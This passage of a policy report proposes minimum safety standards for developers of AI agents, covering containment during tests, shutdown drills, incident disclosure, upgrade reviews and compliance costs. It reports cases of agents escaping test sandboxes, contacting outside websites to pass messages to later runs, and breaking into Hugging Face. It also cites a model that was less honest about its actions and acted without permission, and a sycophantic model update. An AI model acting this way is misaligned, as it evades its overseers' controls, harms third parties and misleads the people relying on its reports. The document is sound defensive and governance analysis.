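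If the invoice agent split a 12,000-euro invoice to avoid asking for approval, that would be a control incident. The agencies specifically mention unauthorised financial transactions. If an attacker hijacks the agent with a forged invoice, the agencies treat the resulting payment as instructed, because the attacker asked for it. The wholesaler loses money either way, so a minimum standard should require reports of both. It would be a near-miss if someone discovered that a test copy of the agent held a working key to the real bank account before the copy had paid anyone.

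The definitions fit the 2026 cases well. The agencies' examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error, so a company could not exclude an incident from its count by blaming the tester. OpenAI's agents were already getting around its controls in May, so by this definition the company had an incident, not just a warning, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

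### Advice from the US and Australia

Several of the US practices correspond to particular failures. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, in which each run gets a new environment that is never reused. This would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages for later runs, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, in which each agent worked alone.

The agencies also recommend strict allowlists and a monitored gateway for any network access. An enforced allowlist would have contained the agents in Irregular's tests, but probably not OpenAI's, since the package service would have been on the list. This weakness makes it more important that developers also follow the agencies' advice to design controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which rules out relying on a single sandbox.

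Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to use short-lived credentials they can revoke quickly, and to test their emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The guidance covers agents being tested for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence, and excludes production environments. An agent researching medicine prices seems to fall outside it, even though such an agent caused Australia's own incident. A minimum standard should require containment based on what the agent can access, whatever the test is meant to measure.

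### The victims

One of the ten practices in the US text is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. However, Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the text leaves victims dangerously exposed.

But all of this is voluntary, and a reporting channel only helps victims who know that something has happened and whose agent did it. The companies in Anthropic's tests noticed nothing. Hugging Face did notice, but OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. The developer usually has the records that identify the victim, so it should have to notify the victim without waiting for a report.

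### What the cases cannot show

Companies decide most of what the public learns about such incidents. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites until researchers published the evidence, including about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Reuters then found more than ten other sites the agents had used to communicate. This activity was closer to spam than hacking, but the delay in disclosing it suggests that other incidents remain unknown.

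Outside reviews have limits too. METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident without payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and excluded from it the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its plans for fixing the problems.

The cases also provide little evidence about rates, because nobody knows how many comparable runs went well. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its wider search covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower because the wider search included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an invoice agent would exceed its limits.

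Most of the cases happened in tests where developers had removed safeguards and told the agent to hack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its production instructions and scaffold could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This is reassuring about finished products, but Replit's customer and the Australian government were not running hacking tests. Smaller failures in ordinary businesses may also go unreported because nobody searches the logs.

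### Containment during tests

Adversarial testing can cause harm. When the accounting software firm tests its invoice agent with forged invoices, it tries to make the agent send money to the wrong account. If the test copy of the agent has a real bank token, a successful attack will send real money there.

Before a test that could lead an agent to take harmful actions, the developer should therefore:

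- build a fresh environment with simulated services and no real credentials
- run a script that tries to contact the internet and the real services, and start the test only if every attempt fails
- cut off internet access for any internal service the agent can use
- state the permitted targets and actions as instructions, and give the agent a way to report that a task is impossible
- run a monitor outside the sandbox that stops the test if the agent goes beyond its scope

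If a test needs the internet, the developer should first show that the monitor can detect and stop forbidden actions. The whole list should take the accounting firm little work, since the firm needs a simulated bank for its tests anyway. The evidence for the connection check is strong, because the same mistake affected three large companies. The list would not guarantee that a very capable agent stays contained, as OpenAI's experience shows.

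### Shutdown drills

Developers should also rehearse a shutdown before launch and at least once a quarter. At the accounting firm, a manager could raise a false alarm without warning. Staff would cancel the agent's token, and a script would then request a small payment to check that the bank refuses it. The firm would record how long this took and what happened to unfinished payments.

OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is too slow for the invoice agent, which can spend its daily allowance in under a minute. Software should pause agents that can do damage this quickly, and a person should then decide whether to restart them. A false alarm would then delay some invoices by a few hours, which most suppliers would not notice.

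The case for drills is less direct than the case for containment. None of these incidents is evidence that drills shorten failures, and the quarterly interval is a judgement. But OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and did not permanently stop the tests, and a drill can expose that sort of confusion.

### Incident reports

The public record shows how slowly news of incidents can travel without a duty to report them.

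| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, other three | From April | July | Anthropic |
| Google | May | September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | June | September | The Australian government |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

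Disclosure was quickest in the case where the victim noticed the attack. A standard should require developers to tell affected parties within 72 hours of discovering an incident. This is feasible, since Anthropic began contacting organisations three days after it identified the first incidents, even with a weekend in between. New York will also give large model developers 72 hours to report incidents to the state.

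The first report should state only facts: what the agent did, when, to which systems, and with which model and tools. Explanations can come later, since Anthropic's first explanation lasted less than two months. The developer should send the same facts to the model provider and any outside tester involved, and the provider and tester should warn other customers who may have the same fault. The developer should also record near-misses and share those involving a component other companies use.

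If the deadline starts at discovery, developers have an incentive not to look for incidents. The standard should therefore also require developers to keep logs and regularly search them for forbidden actions. For the invoice agent, the daily comparison of bank statements with orders would cover payments, and a weekly search for refused requests would catch many failed attempts.

Companies may still fear that they will lose customers if they report incidents honestly, especially if their competitors stay silent. A certifier could reduce that fear by keeping near-miss reports confidential and by not withdrawing a certificate because of a single incident that the developer reported on time and fixed. It should withdraw the certificate if the developer hides an incident.

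## Reviewing upgrades: evidence from model updates and regulated industries

An upgrade can make an agent better at its job but less safe, and the usual checks before release can miss the loss of safety. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model that was better at finishing hard tasks than its predecessor but less honest about what it had done. Medical-device makers and nuclear plant operators already follow rules on which changes need a new safety review. Agent developers can borrow much from those rules, except when a supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

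### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their most famous result, reported in the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. On this larger test, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between versions, a smaller drop than on the primes alone. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong.

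The criticism was right about the size of the drop, but the June version did behave differently. It mostly gave a one-word answer, while the March version usually followed the instruction to reason step by step. Anyone testing an agent can make the same mistake as the original paper, for example by testing it only on forged invoices.

The study also shows how an update can break the software around a model. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, 70% of the programs worked, so the update had improved GPT-4's code but made it harder for other software to use.

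Chen and colleagues also updated the model inside a simple agent that searched Wikipedia. With GPT-4, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version had often ignored the answer format the scaffold required. With GPT-3.5, the share fell by almost 9%. The two updates also had opposite effects on safety. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%.

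Much of this can be missed by looking only at total scores. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some variation is random, so the researchers ran the same version twice to measure it. On an opinion survey, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of its June version on 7.0%, while the March and June versions disagreed on 27%. An agent developer can use the same method with little effort.

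These models are long obsolete, but replacing an agent's model still has uneven effects on safety. Gemini 3 Pro resisted Gray Swan's saved attacks better than its predecessor, and Anthropic's newer models were less reckless than Mythos 5 in a simulated hacking test. In the next two updates, the newer model was not safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the checks before launch had found:

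- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

No test before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust its good test scores over the vague doubts of a few experts.

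OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also used those ratings in the trial with real users, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it. The invoice agent could also pass a trial just by pleasing its users, since a bookkeeper may well prefer an agent that pays faster and asks fewer questions.

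By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback that took around 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the company had released the update to 1% of them and watched for the same few days, about five million people would have received it. But a slower release would have helped only if someone had been looking for this problem.

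OpenAI now treats deception, unreliability and similar behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement. It also promised to announce subtle updates after concluding that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is a good reason for agent developers to review every model change, even those the provider calls minor.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the slower releases of 2026

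OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

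In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. The same trade-off applies to the invoice agent, whose owner wants it to keep trying when the bank's system is down but to stop when a payment needs approval.

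OpenAI was releasing models quickly when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Withholding one version did not stop the company from competing, since the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

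OpenAI has published guidelines for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its work. The long-term goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

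The guidelines contain several checks that a much smaller company could use. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another staff member must write a dissent looking for holes in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company needs a plan for pausing runs if a new flaw undermines the argument. Gibson also lists the ability to roll back among the guidelines. At the accounting firm, one engineer could spend a day writing the case against an upgrade. A written dissent like this would have given the GPT-4o testers' doubts a formal place in the decision.

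Anthropic has slowed down at an earlier stage. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

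Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It is therefore unlikely to give agent developers much more time to prepare, but it could still help them if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make a safer model.

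In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, along with limits on the speed of development. Like existing laws on models, these laws would not cover what an agent developer does with the model.

### Existing rules on changes

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide which changes are large enough to review. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework for agents addresses the same problem. It lists four kinds of trigger for a change review and sorts changes into three classes, which let a developer focus on the changes that matter.

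The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have them assessed again after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. If another company makes such a modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

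The word "foresee" may create a loophole. A provider might write in its first assessment that it expects to update the model from time to time, and then argue that any new model was foreseen. The rule works only if the assessment describes the planned change in enough detail for someone to test it.

For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice requires a signatory to update its model report if it has reason to think that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing at run time and new kinds of use. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. OpenAI's governance framework has similar triggers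 and a formal review at least every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, deals with planned changes in more detail. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. The plan has three parts, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

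- **Description of modifications:** the firm may replace the model with a newer one from the same provider, but may not add tools or raise payment limits.
- **Modification protocol:** the firm states its test data, its pass marks and how it will release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the firm sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls the risks, and how the changes might affect each other.

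The last point applies to GPT-4o, where changes that seemed harmless individually caused problems together. The firm also has to set the pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't relax them for an upgrade its customers are waiting for.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, operators of American nuclear plants can make some changes without asking the regulator. The version the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1999 requires prior approval if a change alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these concern a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency or severity of accidents or equipment failures. Two cover new types of accident and failures with new results. The last two cover the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and changes to the methods of safety analysis.

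The operator applies these criteria itself. It must keep a written evaluation, open to inspectors, of each change it makes without approval, and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. The regulator therefore does not have to review every new pump, but it relies on operators to judge their own changes honestly.

### What carries over to agents

Agent developers could use the nuclear criteria with little change. Before changing the invoice agent, the firm would ask whether the change could make a known harm more likely or more expensive, allow a new kind of harm, weaken a hard limit, or make the old tests less meaningful. If any answer is yes, the change needs a full review by someone who did not build it.

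A nuclear operator starts with a long safety analysis of a plant whose physics engineers understand well, but nobody has a comparable analysis of everything a language model might do. Almost any new model could fail in a new way, so a change of model should always get the full review.

The FDA's plan is easier to apply to an agent with a narrow job, such as making payments, than to a general research agent, because the firm can define a correct payment in advance. AI agents have no equivalent of the FDA to approve the plan, but a certifier or a large customer could do so.

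All these rules assume that whoever is responsible for the product decides when it changes, but an agent developer often doesn't. If the provider updates the model behind a name such as "latest", the accounting firm may end up running a different agent without changing anything itself. A rule that requires a review before each change can't help a firm that doesn't know about the change.

The firm can reduce the problem by using a fixed, dated version of the model and signing a contract that requires the provider to give notice before altering or retiring it. It can also run the same 50 invoices through the agent every day. This test would immediately reveal a change like the one in GPT-4's code formatting, but not a rise of six harmful actions per 1,000 runs, which would add only about one failure every three days.

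If the provider offers neither fixed model versions nor notice of updates, the firm has to rely on its hard limits on what the agent can do. A minimum standard should require a person's approval before such an agent makes large payments.

### An upgrade of the invoice agent

Suppose the provider releases a stronger model, and the firm wants its invoice agent to use it. The firm first records the full configuration of both versions of the agent, and nobody may alter either version during the review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which is a useful example for the firm's own records. In an entry six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

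The firm then classifies the change. Its classes could be these:

| Class | Examples | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A new layout for the monthly report | Ordinary software tests and a check of the hard limits |
| Moderate | Reworded instructions, a new way of reading scanned bills | The above and regression tests |
| Major | Any change of model, a new tool, a wider permission, more computing per task | The above, adversarial tests, a run without side effects and a staged release |

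The new model makes this a major change. If the firm also wants to reword the instructions, it should test each change separately to see its effect, and then test both together, because only the combination will go into use.

The firm then runs regression tests, giving the old and new agents the same genuine, forged and awkward invoices. It runs the old agent twice to see how much its answers vary by chance, and compares the results invoice by invoice as well as in total. It also writes new attacks for the new agent, since attacks that worked on the old one may fail for reasons that have little to do with security.

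If the new agent passes, it runs for two weeks without side effects. It receives copies of the wholesaler's real invoices, but its payment tool connects to a simulated bank and it has no real credentials. The old agent keeps doing the real work. At 20 payments a day, this produces 280 decisions to compare, and the bookkeeper reviews the ones where the agents disagree. If none of the 280 is harmful, the true rate of harmful decisions is probably no higher than about 1%. The run cannot show how the new agent would respond to a supplier's reply, because no supplier hears from it.

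The firm then releases the new agent in stages. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes similar advice in the first version of Singapore's framework, to limit an agent at first to certain users or features. If the firm has 1,000 customers, it could start with ten and cap the agent's payments at 1,000 euros a day for each. The agent could then wrongly pay out at most 10,000 euros a day, compared with 100 million if the firm switched every customer at once under the normal cap.

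If each of the ten customers' agents makes ten small payments a day, together they make 700 in a week. At nine harmful payments per 1,000, about six of those would be harmful, and the daily comparison of bank statements with orders should find them. The firm moves on to 100 customers only if a named person has reviewed the results and signed off.

Throughout the release, the firm keeps the old agent ready to take over. Besides a copy of the old code, this requires that the provider still offers the old model, that the old agent can read any memory the new one has written, and that the old agent's last safety test has not expired. OpenAI needed a day to roll back GPT-4o, which is far too slow for an agent that makes payments, so the firm should suspend payments before rolling back. Staff should practise the rollback before the release, since an untested one may fail.

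### A gate that catches a tripled rate

The regression tests are useful only if a bad result stops the upgrade. Suppose that in testing, the old agent takes a harmful action, such as paying the wrong supplier, on 3 of 1,000 invoices, and the new agent does so on 9. If each error can lose up to 5,000 euros, the maximum loss per 1,000 invoices rises from 15,000 euros to 45,000.

A plausible condition for approving the upgrade is that the rate of harmful actions rises by no more than two percentage points. The rise from 0.3% to 0.9% is 0.6 points, so the upgrade passes. The new agent would still have passed with 23 harmful actions, nearly eight times as many as the old one. A two-point limit may be fine for spelling mistakes, but it is far too loose for rare, serious failures.

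Another plausible gate fails the upgrade only if the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the two agents were equally safe, each of the 12 harmful runs would be about equally likely to come from either, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time. The rise is therefore not significant, and the upgrade passes again. With 1,000 runs of each agent, this gate would miss a real tripling more often than not. It also rewards developers for testing less, because fewer runs are less likely to show a significant difference.

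Both gates let the upgrade through unless someone shows that it is worse. A better gate makes the developer show that the upgrade is safe enough. As with adversarial tests, the developer can declare a maximum rate of harmful runs beforehand, say 1%, and compare it with the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. The old agent had 3 harmful runs, so its highest plausible rate is about 0.8% and it passes. The new agent had 9, which raises that rate to about 1.6%, so the upgrade fails.

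With 1,000 runs, this gate allows at most four harmful actions. A new agent exactly as safe as the old one would still fail about 18% of the time by chance. The firm can reduce these false alarms by running more tests. But in a very large test, an agent with a true harmful-action rate of 0.9% would pass a limit of 1%, even though its rate was three times that of the old agent.

The standard therefore also needs a relative limit. Nuclear industry guidance, which the regulator has endorsed, treats an increase in the likelihood of an equipment malfunction as more than minimal if the calculated likelihood more than doubles. An agent standard could likewise hold back any upgrade whose harmful rate has more than doubled. Counts as low as 3 and 9 could differ this much by chance, so the developer should be able to clear the upgrade with a larger test whose size is fixed in advance. A test with about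 2,600 runs of each agent would detect a real tripling of the rate four times out of five.

Comparing individual runs can also help. If the new agent failed on the same three invoices as the old one and on six more, six invoices went from safe to harmful and none went the other way. If the upgrade had made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen only about 3% of the time, so the same totals would be significant. The firm should read all nine transcripts whether or not the difference is significant. Nine payments to a slightly wrong supplier may have a simple cause, while one split invoice may be a reason to reject the model.

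### Security fixes and the emergency route

The main objection to upgrade reviews is that they delay safety improvements as well as risky changes. Suppose the new model cuts the success rate of forged invoices from 3% to 1%, and the wholesaler receives ten forgeries during the two-week run without side effects. Keeping the old model for those two weeks raises the expected loss by 1,000 euros (10 × 2% × 5,000), which is small compared with the extra 30,000 euros per 1,000 invoices that the agent with the tripled rate could lose.

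The objection is much stronger when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. If criminals are using a known weakness in the payment code, a two-week wait could cost 100,000 euros a day. Regulated industries make exceptions for such cases. The FDA generally does not require a new application for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity. In an emergency, a nuclear operator may depart from its licence if it needs to act immediately to protect the public and has no adequate alternative within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the action.

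Agents need a similar route. A firm should be able to restrict an agent without prior review, by removing a tool, lowering a cap or suspending payments, because the agent can then do less. These restrictions often give the firm enough time to test a proper fix. The firm should still check for side effects soon after imposing them, since suppliers can suffer if payments stop for long.

If a restriction is not enough, the developer could release an urgent fix under these conditions:

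- the fix adds no tools, permissions or spending power
- a named person who did not write it approves it and records the reason
- the agent passes the script that checks its hard limits and a short set of regression tests
- payments have a lower cap, or need a person's approval, until the full review is finished
- the developer completes that review within seven days or withdraws the fix

The seven days are a judgement, and a complicated agent may need longer. A new model should not normally qualify, even if the provider describes it as more secure, because it changes far more than the flaw. If the provider withdraws the old model because of a serious weakness, the firm may have to switch to a new one, and the invoice agent should then start again with the ten-customer limits.

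Developers will be tempted to call ordinary upgrades emergencies. A certifier can discourage this by counting how often each developer uses the emergency route and reading the recorded reasons. One use in a year was probably for a real emergency, but a developer that uses the route every month is probably avoiding its reviews.

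## What developers do now and what a standard would cost them

Most developers of AI agents publish little about safety. At the end of 2025, developers had published results from their own safety tests for only five of 30 leading agents. A small firm could afford many of the safety measures that the evidence so far supports, but it would need help from its model provider, its bank and an outside tester for the rest.

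### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that anyone could use without programming. Twelve were chat applications, five controlled a browser or device, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers did not test the agents. They filled in 45 fields for each one from public documents and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

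| What the public could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general safety framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |

The researchers found documented outside testing for three agents and no information about it for 23.

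These figures cover what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent. Anywhere from five to 30 developers could therefore have run safety tests. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results, so outsiders cannot tell how long the test took.

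A company's decision not to publish safety results is still weak evidence of a problem, because a company with good results has a reason to advertise them. Nine of the agents had published capability scores, often without any safety scores. But a company may also withhold safety results to avoid helping attackers, or publish none because it relies on tests of the underlying model, which the index did not count.

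Safety information was missing for 66% of the relevant fields on business platforms and 44% for chat applications. An accounting software firm that built its invoice agent on such a business platform would therefore have little safety information to rely on. The index leaves out agents with a single narrow job, such as paying invoices, and its information is almost a year old.

A standard could settle most of this without forcing companies to publish everything. If developers had to show their test records to an auditor, a missing record would count as a failure.

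### What the large vendors supply

A requirement costs less to meet if developers can buy what they need. Ansari used documentation from 22 May 2026 to compare what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI offered developers, and covered Amazon's Bedrock in less detail.

All four let a developer define an agent's tools and the format of their inputs, but the firm still has to write its own validation for account numbers.

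The vendors differed more on sandboxes. According to Ansari, only OpenAI supplied one as a finished product, with its own files, command line and snapshots. The others mainly told customers how to build one. Anthropic, for instance, provided a sample container for its computer-use tool but left customers to run it. This is a strict reading, since Google also offered an isolated environment for running code and Anthropic runs one code tool on its own servers. Those services suit short programs better than they suit an agent that works on a company's own machines.

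The vendors' shutdown procedures mostly serve the vendors. They cover, for example, when Anthropic suspends a customer and how OpenAI announces it is retiring a model. The wholesaler needs a way to stop its own agent, and the accounting firm has to build one.

A vendor can close a platform that developers rely on for testing. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026, so a firm that ran its regression tests there would have had to move them. None of the vendors cryptographically signs test results, so a certifier has to trust the developer's copy or run the tests again.

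### What companies that use agents report

Surveys of deployers suggest that supervision is loose. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's approval, while 49% can audit every action. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 21% (70 + 51 − 100) let agents act without approval and cannot audit every action.

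*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the analyst firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. That could mean opening the wrong folder or paying the wrong supplier, so we can't tell much about harm from the figure. More than half of the 3,600 decision-makers covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) said their AI could act on its own.

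Companies may be getting more careful. In a July 2026 VentureBeat survey, 75% of organisations using agents let them make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August the share was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). A 19-point fall in one month is suspiciously large, and a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

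*My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. Dedicated controls were least common for the software that connects a model to its tools, the data an agent reads while working and the agent's credentials, though general security tools may cover some of these. One in eight respondents said their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable for AI security, and another one in eight said several leaders shared the job with nobody in charge. Naming a responsible person costs almost nothing, so a standard can reasonably require it of every developer.

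### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A few model providers let outsiders look more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

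This kind of reassurance might not hold after the next capability jump. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

METR called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's comments changed none of the review's conclusions.

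METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. At the recent rate, time horizons almost double in that time.

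An outside review can also go out of date before it is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview three weeks later.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei has promised to give evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, and has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time, which a bank cannot do to its regulator.

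Gyges is right about authority, but METR's reviews were still useful. METR (2026) had already told Anthropic in May that the evidence in an earlier risk report was inadequate, though it accepted the report's conclusion. To keep developers from suppressing bad results, a standard should give outside testers a contractual right to publish their findings, with redactions only for security, privacy and trade secrets.

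### The bill for a three-person firm

Few prices for testing AI agents are public, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose three people run the accounting software firm, and each works 220 days a year and costs 500 euros a day. An outside tester charges 1,000 euros a day and needs five days for each quarterly test.

| Work | Firm's days, first year | Firm's days, later years |
|---|---|---|
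| Simulated bank, inbox and ledger | 15 | 3 |
| Tokens, payment checks and a script to test them | 12 | 0 |
| Helping the outside tester | 4 | 4 |
| Three upgrade reviews | 15 | 15 |
| Log searches, shutdown drills and incident records | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **58** | **34** |

The first year costs 29,000 euros in staff time and 20,000 for the tester, or 49,000 in total. Each later year costs 37,000. The work takes about 9% of the firm's time in the first year and 5% afterwards.

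Running the model adds little to the cost. A test with 300 attacks on each of three forbidden actions, 25 repeats of the best attack on each, and 300 ordinary tasks takes 1,275 runs. At half a euro per run, that is about 640 euros.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the number of customers matters more. The first year costs 49 euros per customer if the firm has 1,000 customers, but 4,900 euros if it has ten. With only ten, the firm might reasonably drop the payment tool and let the agent prepare payments for a person to send. A standard that pushed tiny firms towards that choice would be working as intended.

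Good methods reduce some of the work. In its wider search for break-ins, Anthropic first ran a simple scan for signs of internet access, which cut about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Claude then reviewed only that 2%. The accounting firm could likewise filter its logs for refused payments and read what remains.

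The cost of delay is harder to estimate. An upgrade review with a staged release delays a new model by about a month for most customers. A firm that can afford only three such reviews a year will have to skip many models. Safety takes time at large companies too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026.

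Developers may also earn some of this money back by meeting a standard. Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. A wholesaler that would not otherwise trust a three-person firm with its bank account might do so if the firm had a credible certificate.

### What small developers cannot do alone

Some requirements are out of a small developer's hands whatever its budget.

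| Requirement | Three-person firm | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools, permissions and worst losses | Alone | For the default settings only |
| Payment checks and a script to test them | Alone | Can include them, but users can remove them |
| Sandbox | With free software or a vendor's product | The same |
| Outside adversarial test | Has to pay | Needs a sponsor or volunteers |
| Spending cap outside the agent's reach | Needs the bank | Needs each user's bank |
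| Fixed model version and notice of changes | Needs the model provider | The same, unless users run a downloaded model |
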